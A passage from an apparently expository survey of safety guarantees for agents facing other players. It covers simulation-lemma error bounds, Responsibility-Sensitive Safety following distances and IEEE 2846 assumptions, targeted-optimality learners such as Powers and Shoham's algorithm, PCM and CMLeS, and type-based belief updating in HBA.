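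Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the largest possible loss for an agent that discounts future rewards. Their result is about errors in a model of the environment, but it also covers errors about other players when their behaviour depends only on the current state. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let γ be the discount factor (the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's), and let ε be the largest total variation error in predicting the next state. If the rewards themselves are correct, the error in the policy's predicted value is at most

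$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

An older bound, known as the simulation lemma, gives γε/(1 − γ)² instead. With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, an agent can earn at most 1,000. The older bound allows an error of 999, which rules out almost nothing, while the newer one allows about 500. At ε = 0.01 the older bound exceeds 9,900, nearly ten times the most the agent could lose. The older proof in effect adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and real distributions, which cannot fall below zero.

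No one can improve on the new bound without further assumptions. In the example that shows this, the agent really stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, but in the model it slips with probability ε at each step into a state that gives no reward, much like the car that nobody repairs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how the model learns, because better analysis of the same error can add little.

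To use any of these bounds, a designer needs a value for ε, which can be hard to obtain. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of cooperating agents inside a learned simulator and ask how far the real safety cost can exceed the simulated one. They derive a safety margin: if a policy's simulated cost is below the limit by at least that margin, its real cost meets the limit too. Over the 14 steps that they simulate, the margin is

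$$13.1\,\varepsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P,$$

where ε<sub>c</sub> is the average error in predicting the cost of a step, c<sub>max</sub> the range of that cost, and ε<sub>P</sub> the average total variation error in predicting what happens next. The second coefficient is larger because a wrong prediction about the next state affects the cost of all later steps.

Once ε<sub>P</sub> passes 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap that could occur. The best limit on ε<sub>P</sub> that Shmueli and Shperberg could get from their training data was above 1, which rules nothing out. They could measure the gap directly, though, and found that the simulator underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in both a StarCraft battle and a task with a simulated running robot. Their method therefore adjusts the penalty on unsafe behaviour according to the cost of real episodes. This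 avoids relying on the simulator's total, but the team must incur a cost before the method can measure it.

Shmueli and Shperberg also prove that the error in predicting a team is at most the sum of the errors in predicting its members, plus a term for correlations between them. If a model predicts each member separately, the correlation term remains even when every individual prediction is perfect. In the example of the two drivers hurrying for the same train, the individual error rates are zero, but the total variation distance is still 0.095.

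### When several members of a team deviate

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use total variation distance to study a trained team in which m members stop acting as expected because their observations are slightly wrong. If these members deviate for one step, the team's expected discounted safety cost rises by at most

$$2m^2\varepsilon L c\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

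Here ε is the size of the error in the observations, and L is the most that a policy's action probabilities can shift per unit of error. The number c sets how much a single member can influence future safety costs, and p is the largest chance that any joint action leads from the current state to an unsafe one.

The bound grows with the square of m, the number of deviating members, because m enters it twice. The distance between the team's expected and actual behaviour is at most the sum of the members' individual shifts, or mεL. The range of possible safety costs also grows in proportion to m, since each member can add to it. Three deviating members can therefore make the bound nine times as large as it is for one. The factor of 2 seems unnecessary, because multiplying the range by the distance, as in the junction example, gives half as much.

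The result depends on several conditions:

- The members have finished learning, and their policies are fixed.
- Each member chooses its action independently, given what it observes.
- A small error in an observation produces only a small shift in the action probabilities.
- No single member can change the expected future safety cost by more than a fixed amount.
- The remaining members keep their policies and receive correct observations.

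A team member whose controller fails completely breaks the third condition, so the bound does not cover a simple breakdown.

For deviations that continue throughout an episode, Zhu, Jiang and Kong assume that the team originally met its safety limit κ. The cost is then at most κ plus the one-step bound, with p at its largest value over all states, multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma m\varepsilon L}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

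The second part accounts for deviations that take the team into different states, and it makes one term of the bound grow with the cube of m. With γ = 0.99, one deviating member, a 1 per cent shift in its action probabilities, and c = 1, the bound allows the cost to rise by about 590 even with p at zero, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never total more than 100. Unless the designer can show that c is very small, the formula is more useful for showing how risk might grow with the number of deviating members than for certifying a particular team.

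### Hard limits

All of these bounds limit an average or a probability, so a small deviation has a correspondingly small effect, at least for one step. But a single disallowed action can break a guarantee that something will never happen, if that guarantee depends on other players never taking that action.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model from which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive their safe following distance, has this form. It interprets the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules:

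- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- treat right of way as something others give, not something to take;
- be careful where visibility is poor;
- avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The safe following distance formalises the rule about hitting someone from behind. It is the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car in front. Take the earlier example, with both cars at 20 metres per second, the rear car braking at 4 or more and the front car at no more than 8, but let the rear car respond in 0.5 seconds instead of one. In metres, the calculation is

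$$\underbrace{20(0.5)+\tfrac12(2)(0.5)^2}_{10.25}+\underbrace{\frac{21^2}{2(4)}}_{55.125}-\underbrace{\frac{20^2}{2(8)}}_{25}=40.375.$$

The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car again needs five more metres, for a gap of about 45.4 metres.

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front is by induction over time. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car's proper response is to start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that the cars don't collide in the meantime. The car is then back in a safe situation, and the argument repeats. When several cars are nearby, it works out the proper response to each one separately and follows the strictest. This works only because the rules never conflict. If a car also had to speed up when another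 approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The induction fails if the front car brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared even once. Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 40.4 metres and everything else is as bad as the assumptions allow. If the front car brakes at 8.1, the rear car hits it at about 1.5 metres per second. At 10, the impact is at about 6.3 metres per second, or 23 kilometres an hour. The harm grows gradually with the size of the violation, but a promise of no collisions is false in both cases. A violation does not always cause a crash. If the rear car brakes at 4.4 instead of the required 4, it stops in time even when the front car brakes at 10.

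*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked version of such a proof, using a model of RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that there are no collisions along the direction of travel. It also derives monitors from the model that detect when simulated cars deviate from it. The theorem prover greatly reduces the risk of a mistake in the reasoning, but it cannot check whether real drivers brake as gently as the model assumes.

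Sometimes the missing premise is about the agent itself. Koopman and colleagues noticed that the following-distance formula compares only the two cars' final positions, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop. The original proof assumes that the rear car's minimum braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. If the rear car instead brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, with the other numbers unchanged, the rear car would stop well before the front car, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car is faster than the front car while it is still reacting and for a moment afterwards, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

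### What drivers may reasonably assume

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. An overview of the draft by IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This excludes behaviour that is possible in theory but practically never happens. It can include illegal behaviour, and in the standard's junction scenarios road users may ignore signals or take someone else's right of way.

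The standard lists the physical properties that a developer must bound in each of several common situations. When the car is following another, the developer needs only an upper limit on how hard the car in front brakes. When another car is behind, the developer must assume a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking level and a maximum reaction time for that car. The overview writes these limits as symbols without giving numbers. It states that the list of situations is not exhaustive, and it sets no pass or fail criteria.

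The speed a car assumes for pedestrians can greatly affect how it has to drive. A literature review that accompanies the standard includes top speeds for pedestrians of 1.8 metres per second when walking, 4 when jogging and 12.4 when running. The last figure is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A pedestrian six metres from a car's path would reach it in 3.3 seconds at a walk, and in about half a second at the sprinter's speed. A car that had to allow for the sprinter's speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

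The overview cites a German rule that allows an automated vehicle to assume that cars in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Under that rule, the car in the RSS example would have to keep a gap of 45.4 metres. In January 2022, IEEE could point to only one other regulation, a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems that treats any need to brake harder than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre.

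Developers and researchers can fill in other values from data. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving data to get numerical bounds. A companion document from IEEE (2024) gives guidance on choosing values that suit the context, updating them as a situation develops, and validating the choice. IEEE has since approved an amendment to the standard. Data can show how often past drivers exceeded a limit, but future drivers may behave differently, especially if they change their habits in response to automated cars.

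### Public assumptions and cars that still crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may expect of the others. They can differ between wet and dry roads, or between people and machines that react faster. If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents, a situation they call "utopia".

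They also doubt that road testing could replace explicit assumptions. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A public limit on braking is much easier to inspect and correct.

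A car can follow every rule and still crash, because RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, not that it is never in one. Koopman and colleagues, whose research Intel supported while testing RSS in its own fleet, list events that would break the assumptions. The car in front could hit a boulder that has just fallen onto the road and stop faster than its brakes would allow, a lorry could spill its load of slime eels across the road, or another vehicle could swerve away to reveal a much slower one ahead.

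They also describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The car in front slides down and partway up the other side. The car behind has left a large gap, but it reaches the ice and slides down too. The first car then slides backwards and the two collide at the bottom, although both have followed the rules. RSS may assign responsibility for such a crash, but assigning responsibility does not protect the people inside the cars.

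Assuming the worst everywhere would prevent more of these crashes, but few people would accept the following distances it requires. Koopman and colleagues calculate these distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres an hour. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, the safe gap is 727 metres. For two cars with ordinary good brakes on a dry road, it is about 40 metres. They write that choosing a limit that is usually true and calling it the worst case "simply buries the problem".

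Stating the limits publicly seems better than leaving them implicit in each company's software, because outsiders can then check them and investigators can find out which one failed. However, publishing the limits does not make real behaviour more likely to stay within them. The IEEE working group states that its standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios and does not cover errors of perception and prediction.

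Koopman and colleagues propose keeping the proofs but varying the assumptions with driving conditions. They would divide conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, and prove the car safe in each one under that region's limits. The car would estimate which region it is in and switch as conditions change. If a ball rolled into the street, for instance, it would switch to assumptions that allow for a child following. If conditions fell outside every region, the car would fall back on defensive behaviour, usually coming to a stop. Each proof would still be conditional, and the car might choose the wrong region. They left the mathematics of that choice to future work, so their proposal does not yet provide a probability that the car is using the wrong assumptions.

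## Near-best play against a target class, with a floor against everyone else

A car that stops when conditions match none of its assumptions is using a fallback policy. Some research on repeated games includes a fallback in the guarantee, so that a false assumption weakens the guarantee instead of voiding it. Powers and Shoham proposed the version of this guarantee that several later papers build on in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004).

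They consider two players who know the payoffs and see each other's actions. The designer chooses a target class, meaning the policies against which the learner must do nearly as well as possible. The class might contain all stationary policies, for example, or all finite automata with up to *k* internal states. For any tolerances ε and δ, there must be a number of rounds T<sub>0</sub> after which the learner's average payoff meets these requirements with probability at least 1 − δ:

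- **Targeted optimality:** against a member of the target class, the average is at least V<sub>BR</sub> − ε, where V<sub>BR</sub> is what a best response to that opponent would earn.
- **Safety:** against any opponent, the average is at least the security value minus ε.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, the average is at least V<sub>self</sub> − ε. Here V<sub>self</sub> is the least that the player earns in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on.

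In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's. One equilibrium improves on another if it gives every player at least as high a payoff and at least one player a higher payoff. T<sub>0</sub> may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of possible outcomes and the range of payoffs *b*. This rules out algorithms that perform well only in the very distant future.

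Suppose the target class at the junction is all stationary drivers and ε is 0.01. The car must then average at least 0.44 against a driver who forces through 5 per cent of the time, but only −0.01 against a driver who reacts to the car. Worst-case planning over the same class would keep the car waiting in both cases. To meet the new criterion, the car has to learn from experience which driver it faces.

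Powers and Shoham compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors tournaments. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, but the winners exploit other players' habits without exposing their own.

### The algorithm for stationary opponents

Powers and Shoham's algorithm switches between three simple policies. The bully policy commits to the mixture of actions that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent played a best response. At the junction, it crosses every morning and leaves the other driver to learn that yielding is better than colliding. The best-response policy chooses its actions assuming that the opponent will keep drawing from the distribution seen so far. The maximin policy has an expected payoff of at least the security value.

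The game proceeds in stages:

1. **Opening play.** The learner bullies for τ<sub>1</sub> rounds.
2. **Trial period.** For another τ<sub>2</sub> rounds, the learner checks whether its recent payoffs match what bullying should earn. If they fall short, it switches to a best response with a small probability in each round. The randomness helps when two copies meet and bully each other, because one is likely to give way before the other.
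3. **Test for stationarity.** The learner compares the opponent's actions in the first τ<sub>1</sub> rounds with those in the most recent τ<sub>1</sub>. If the two distributions differ by less than a threshold, it treats the opponent as stationary.
4. **Choice of policy.** Against an apparently stationary opponent, the learner settles on a best response to the whole record. Otherwise it goes on bullying if that has paid off. If bullying has failed, it best-responds to the last few rounds and updates its response every round.
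5. **The floor.** From then on, the learner regularly checks its average payoff since the end of the trial period. If this is more than a small margin below the security value, it plays the maximin policy for the next τ<sub>3</sub> rounds. Otherwise it plays the policy it chose.

The floor holds because the chosen policy can lose only a limited amount before the next check, and each round of maximin play earns at least the security value in expectation. As the game goes on, the same loss is spread over more rounds, so the average payoff recovers.

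Powers and Shoham state that the algorithm meets all three requirements for stationary opponents, with T<sub>0</sub> proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, but they omit the proof because of its length. Under this formula, a tolerance ε one tenth as large takes a thousand times as many rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, T<sub>0</sub> is 20 million rounds multiplied by a constant.

### Two tournaments with different winners

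Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm on a wide range of games from GAMUT, a program that generates commonly studied games. They entered it in a tournament with six other learning algorithms and four fixed policies, in which every entrant played every other and a copy of itself. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted towards the score. The results therefore show how well each algorithm plays once it has learned, but not how much payoff it lost while learning.

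The new algorithm earned the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. A fixed bullying policy earned more against it than a second copy did, because the algorithm always yields to a committed bully. When each entrant played a copy of itself, the new algorithm finished a close second to Hyper-Q, a learning algorithm that sometimes found outcomes with a higher total payoff. The new algorithm came first in nearly all the individual games. Powers and Shoham attribute many of the exceptions to how it breaks ties. When several actions are equally good for the learner, it picks the one that gives the opponent the highest payoff.

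*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014), an independent comparison, was less favourable to Powers and Shoham's algorithm. It reimplemented the algorithm and ten others and ran them on 600 GAMUT games. Matches lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 were scored. Q-learning, which does not model other players, had the highest average reward, 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant. Powers and Shoham's algorithm was not among the best choices against any of the eleven opponents.

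It also often fell below the floor. It reached its security value in only 68.0 per cent of runs against fictitious play, a simple learner that best-responds to how often its opponent has played each action, and in 97.7 per cent of runs against Q-learning. Q-learning has no such guarantee, but it fell below its own security value in only 1.8 per cent of all its runs.

These failures do not contradict the theorem, because 100,000 rounds may well be fewer than T<sub>0</sub> and the researchers counted even shortfalls smaller than ε as failures. They also took most of the settings from earlier papers without tuning them, which may have put the more complicated algorithms at a disadvantage. Still, the results suggest that a proven floor may provide little protection in a game of realistic length.

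### More than two players

With more players, a learner may face copies of itself, members of the target class and outsiders at once. Powers and colleagues extended the criterion to this case in 2007 and called the extended version guarded optimality. They call a set of payoffs enforceable if it gives each copy at least its security value and the copies can guarantee it whatever the outsiders do, given the policies of the target-class members. After an initial period of experimentation, the copies must, with probability at least 1 − δ, reach a result that no enforceable set of payoffs improves on by more than ε.

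A cautious assumption is that outsiders may coordinate their random choices while the copies randomise separately. This does not lower the security value, because for any policy the learner follows, some fixed combination of the outsiders' actions hurts it most, and they can play that combination without shared randomness. The assumption matters when a learner tries to earn more than the floor by predicting each outsider from its own record, because those predictions miss correlations, such as between two drivers hurrying for the same train.

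With two players, guarded optimality reduces to targeted optimality, safety and a stronger form of compatibility called auto-compatibility. Two copies of the algorithm must now reach an outcome that no other outcome improves on, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so two copies could meet the 2004 requirement by earning 1 each. Auto-compatibility rules this out because mutual cooperation would give them 3 each. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) adopts the same criteria and focuses on play between copies, where single-round equilibria can give players much less than they could earn by cooperating.

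Powers and colleagues designed an algorithm called PCM(S) to meet the new criterion for stationary opponents. Each copy of the algorithm plays one action for a long stretch and then another. A stationary player is very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, so the copies can distinguish each other from stationary players. They then settle on a joint plan that maximises their total payoff, and monitor the results to detect players who don't cooperate. A copy left with no partners plays its maximin policy.

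In tests with pairs of identical algorithms on each side, PCM(S) had the highest or nearly the highest payoff in every game shown. Four copies playing one another averaged 0.559, compared with 0.340 for the next best algorithm. A single copy facing two other players did less well, because it had no partner and often fell back on maximin play.

### Opponents whose memory length is unknown

PCM(S) can guarantee only the floor against opponents who react to what it does, so a second algorithm, PCM(A), targets players who react to the last *k* rounds. It records how the opponent behaves after every possible history of that length and computes a best response. The exploration period grows exponentially with *k*, because an opponent might play in a way that favors PCM(A) after only one of these histories. Powers and colleagues consider this growth unavoidable. With three players and two actions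 each, there are 8 histories of one round, 32,768 of five rounds and more than a billion of ten.

PCM(A) has to explore histories as long as the longest memory in its target class, even if the actual opponent has a much shorter memory. Chakraborty and Stone's *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010) introduced CMLeS, an algorithm that needs less exploration. The designer sets only an upper limit, K<sub>max</sub>, on the opponent's memory, and the learner estimates the true length, K, during play.

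The learner keeps a separate model of the opponent for every memory length from 0 to K<sub>max</sub>. If the opponent remembers K rounds, models with longer memories should predict no better than the model for K, apart from sampling error. The learner therefore compares each model with the next longer one and chooses the shortest length beyond which all differences are small enough to be due to chance.

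Chakraborty and Stone give the example of an opponent who remembers one round and plays action *a* with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what happened in it. A model without memory must use one probability for all four cases, and even the best choice, 0.45, is off by 0.25 in two of them. By the paper's formula, the learner can reliably reject this model after seeing each case (8/ψ²) ln(4/ρ) times, where ψ is the smallest possible error of a model whose memory is too short and ρ is the tolerated chance of a mistake. With ψ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 767 times per case.

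In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Chakraborty and Stone set K<sub>max</sub> to 10 and tested the learner against two players who defect if the learner has defected in any of the last five rounds. It identified the memory length after about 2,000 rounds and was playing almost optimally by about round 16,000. Against players who followed the same rule half the time and otherwise acted at random, it took about 30,000 rounds. PCM(A) was still exploring at random at the end of both tests.

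These results depend on practical shortcuts. In a later, longer version, *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (2013), Chakraborty and Stone explain that the theory requires far too many visits to be practical. Their implementation instead treats an estimate as reliable after 20 visits and leaves out the separate exploration rounds that the proof relies on. The experiments show that the approach can work, but they don't test the algorithm for which the guarantee was proved.

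The version of CMLeS printed in the 2010 conference proceedings also failed to guarantee its floor. It could settle on a short-memory model of an opponent who did not fit any such model, and then go on earning less than its security value. Chakraborty and Stone later published a correction, in which the learner checks its average payoff at intervals and plays its maximin policy for long enough to make up any shortfall. A learner needs to monitor its payoffs separately from its model, because the model that fits best may still be a bad one.

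The same check protects the learner if the designer sets K<sub>max</sub> too low. CMLeS then uses the best model it can find within the limit, but only the floor is still guaranteed. Setting a very high limit is impractical because the memory the algorithm needs grows exponentially with K<sub>max</sub>.

### Tit-for-Tat and the stationary assumption

An opponent outside the target class can look exactly like a member. Suppose a learner assumes that its opponent is stationary but faces Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Powers and Shoham's version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier one, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever a stationary opponent does, so the learner defects.

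Against Tit-for-Tat, the learner earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 1,003 over 1,000 rounds. Constant cooperation would have earned 3 a round, or 3,000 in total. The floor holds because the security value is 1, but targeted optimality does not apply because Tit-for-Tat is outside the target class.

The learner cannot detect the mistake from its data. Once the learner defects every time, Tit-for-Tat does too, and so looks like a stationary opponent that always defects. The 2004 algorithm's test would also miss the mistake. Bullying in this game means defecting, so Tit-for-Tat's first τ<sub>1</sub> moves differ from its last τ<sub>1</sub> moves only in the opening cooperation. The algorithm would classify the opponent as stationary and keep defecting.

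A learner can find the mistake only by varying its own behaviour. PCM(S) does this when it plays two different actions to identify its copies. Tit-for-Tat would copy both, and the change would show that it is not stationary. PCM(S) would then treat it as a possible partner and try mutual cooperation, and Tit-for-Tat would cooperate in return. The criterion does not guarantee this result when the target class is stationary players, but PCM(A) does guarantee it, because Tit-for-Tat remembers only one round.

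Learners that minimise external regret have the same problem, because that measure leaves out the opponent's reactions. Powers and colleagues suggested in 2007 that a stronger measure of regret might resolve the conflict. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) develops such a measure, a form of policy regret. In experiments on games such as Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best for both players but risky, learners that minimised this measure could reach more cooperative outcomes with higher rewards.

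### Exploitation by outsiders

An outsider who knows the target class could design a policy to exploit the learner. Chakraborty and Stone accept this as unavoidable, because any algorithm that fully exploits one class of policies leaves itself open to exploitation by another. Powers and colleagues argue that this need not hurt the learner. In games where cooperation helps both sides, an outsider who understands the learner may use that knowledge to coordinate with it. In more adversarial games, the floor still guarantees the learner a minimum payoff.

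The reply is sound, but the floor can be far below what the learner could have earned, as it is against Tit-for-Tat. Powers and colleagues addressed such cases with a two-player variant of PCM(A) that begins by teaching the opponent to play a particular action. It offers the opponent more than the opponent's security value for playing that action and punishes any other. In their tests, this variant did significantly better than PCM(A) against opponents outside the target class.

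The floor itself can also be exploited. In the game of Chicken, two players choose whether to dare or yield. Each cell gives the learner's payoff first:

| | Other dares | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Learner dares | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Learner yields | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The learner's security value is 1, which it gets by yielding. Suppose the other player knows that the learner must average at least 1 − ε and decides to dare every time. The learner earns 1 whenever it yields and 0 whenever it dares, so it has to yield in at least a fraction 1 − ε of rounds. The other player then averages at least 4(1 − ε), almost the highest payoff in the game. If the two players took turns daring, each would average 2.5.

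This example comes from Powers and colleagues. They had considered requiring that no player could gain by switching to another algorithm when the others use the proposed one. The example proves that no algorithm with a safety floor can meet this requirement in Chicken, so they kept the floor and dropped the requirement. The same problem could arise on the road if drivers know that an automated car will always give way in the end. They then have a reason to force their way through, and that reason grows stronger as the car's caution becomes more dependable.

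### Harm during exploration

Exploration can do damage that later learning cannot repair. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one opponent defects forever once the learner defects, a policy known as grim trigger, while another defects forever once the learner cooperates.

Powers and colleagues respond by comparing the learner only with what it can still achieve after the exploration period. A learner that has provoked grim trigger can then earn 1 a round forever and still fully meet the criterion, because it can no longer earn more. Chakraborty and Stone instead exclude opponents who can make the best outcome permanently unreachable. The players in their experiments forgive a defection after five rounds of cooperation.

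Both responses make the theorem provable, but neither prevents the harm. This is acceptable when mistakes during exploration do little damage, as in a simulated game. If an early mistake can destroy the car or injure someone, the best result still achievable afterwards is a poor standard for judging the learner.

Exploration can cause large losses even when they are not permanent. In their rerun of the 2004 algorithm, Zawadzki and colleagues set the opening period to 10,000 rounds and the trial period to 80,000, with a 0.00005 chance of abandoning bullying in each trial round. With these settings, a car at the junction that met a driver who always forced through would collide 10,000 times before it could switch to stopping, and then about 20,000 more times on average before it did. At a loss of 10 per collision, it would need about 30 million rounds for its average payoff per round to recover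 to −0.01.

Some researchers therefore limit the total loss instead of the average, much as work on poker gives a program a loss budget. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) describes an algorithm whose total loss relative to a chosen cautious policy stays below a constant, however long the game lasts, while its average payoff approaches that of the best fixed response. This works only for some cautious policies. The paper cites an earlier proof that no algorithm can do both if the cautious policy is a single action and the learner sees only its own payoffs. At the junction, the cautious policy is a single action, waiting, so a car that learned about drivers only from its own payoffs could not learn when to cross while keeping its total loss below a constant.

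### A floor on the average and a single catastrophe

A floor on average payoff also allows individual disasters if enough good rounds make up for them. Even with ε = 0, a car that collides in one crossing out of eleven, or about 18,000 times over 200,000 mornings, meets the floor at the junction.

The designer could try to prevent this by giving collisions a much larger penalty, but the time bound for the 2004 algorithm grows with the cube of the payoff range. Raising the penalty from 10 points to a million increases the range from 11 to about a million and makes T<sub>0</sub> about 750 trillion times as long. The learner could still collide before then. To rule out collisions entirely, the designer needs a separate constraint on the learner's actions that applies from the first round, including while it is exploring.

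## Lists of possible behaviours with probabilities attached

The learners described so far can need many thousands of rounds, partly because they start without estimates of which policies in their target class are more likely. A designer who knows more about the other players can write a short list of complete policies and attach a probability to each. Game theorists call each entry a type. John Harsanyi used types in the 1960s to model games in which players have private information. He assumed that everyone knows the true list and probabilities, but a designer whose software will interact with unfamiliar players knows neither.

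Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, introduced Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) for this situation. "Ad hoc" means that the agents have agreed on nothing beforehand. The designer supplies the list, and a type can be any program that turns the history so far into action probabilities, including one that reacts to the agent or learns. In a repeated game with one other player, HBA first computes the posterior, which is the probability of each type θ after a history H:

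$$\Pr(\theta\mid H)=\frac{L(H\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}L(H\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

Here P is the prior, the probability that the designer gave each type at the start, and L measures how well a type predicted the other player's actions. HBA then works out the expected payoff of each of its own actions a,

$$E(a\mid H)=\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta\mid H)\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid H,\theta)\Big[u(a,b)+\gamma\max_{a'}E(a'\mid H,a,b)\Big],$$

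and takes the action with the highest. In this formula b is the other player's action, π(b | H, θ) is the probability of b under type θ, u is the payoff from the current round and γ is the discount factor. The last term is the expected payoff from playing on after this round.

Suppose the list for the junction contains a calm driver, with a prior of 0.9, who forces through 5 per cent of the time, and a pushy driver, with a prior of 0.1, who forces through half the time. The car's estimate of q is 0.095, just above the limit of 1/11, so it waits. If the driver yields that morning, the probability of the calm type rises to 0.945, the estimate falls to 0.075, and the car crosses the next day. If the driver forces through, the probability of the calm type falls to 0.47, the estimate rises to 0.29, and the car keeps waiting. A learner that allowed for every stationary policy the driver might follow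 would need far more than one morning of evidence.

HBA can also take account of what an action would reveal. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a version in which the agent updates its beliefs along each imagined future, so an action's estimated value includes any benefit from helping to tell the types apart. The computation needed for this planning grows exponentially with factors such as the number of players and actions, so practical versions look only a few steps ahead or sample some of the possible futures.

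Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested HBA in a simulated foraging task, where, with just a few types, it did significantly better than three general-purpose learning algorithms. It then played repeated games against visitors at a public science exhibition. In the prisoner's dilemma, its moves led people to cooperate, and in rock-paper-scissors it won significantly more often than they did.

Researchers now study such problems as ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation with unfamiliar partners. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the traditional approach is to update beliefs over a fixed list of teammates, while more recent methods use neural networks that learn to summarise a partner's policy. However, *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still includes a "possibly incomplete" list of teammates' attributes, such as their types, among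 the inputs to the problem.

### Three ways to weigh the evidence

The formula for the posterior does not specify how to compute L. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) compares three ways of doing so.

The product posterior is the standard choice. It multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to each observed action:

$$L(H\mid\theta)=\prod_{\tau}\pi(b_\tau\mid H_\tau,\theta).$$

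If the other player has one fixed type, and the list gives that type a positive prior probability, HBA's predictions of future play eventually become as accurate as desired. This condition is harder to meet when the other players are also learning, because the list must then include policies that adapt to the agent's learning.

The agent can predict correctly without ever identifying the other player's type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, two types choose action C as long as the agent chose C in the previous round. If the agent chooses D, one type switches to D forever with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Suppose the two types have equal priors, the agent chooses D once, and the other player switches immediately. The agent then assigns probability 5/6 to the second type. Both types now choose D forever, so later play can't change this belief, but the agent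 predicts correctly whichever type it faces.

The product posterior breaks down if the player's type can change. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the player draws one of them at random each round. Once both actions have appeared, each type has assigned probability zero to an observed action, so both products are zero and the posterior is undefined.

The sum posterior avoids this by adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the same example, each type's score grows with the number of times its action appears, so the agent's beliefs approach the correct probabilities of one half each. But the sum posterior fails in an easier case. Suppose the player always plays A, and the list contains that type and one that plays A or B with equal probability. After t rounds the scores are t and t/2, so the sum posterior gives the random type a probability of 1/3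 forever. The product posterior would favour the correct type by 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the sum posterior learns the true probabilities if two averages fall to zero over time. The first measures the overlap between types, which is high when several of them would have taken the observed action. The second measures how randomly the types act. In the failed example these averages are 0.75 and 0.5. They argue that learning agents usually become less random with experience, and that a list of near-identical types wastes computation anyway. The condition still seems demanding for a car, since human drivers may never become predictable. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by adding a type. In the example with changing types, the product posterior works once the list includes a type that picks A or B with equal probability each round.

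With several other players, both of these posteriors treat the players' types as independent. Suppose two players each draw the always-A or the always-B type every round, but never the same one. Each player's own record is half A and half B, so the sum posterior gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, although two of them never occur. The correlated posterior scores whole combinations:

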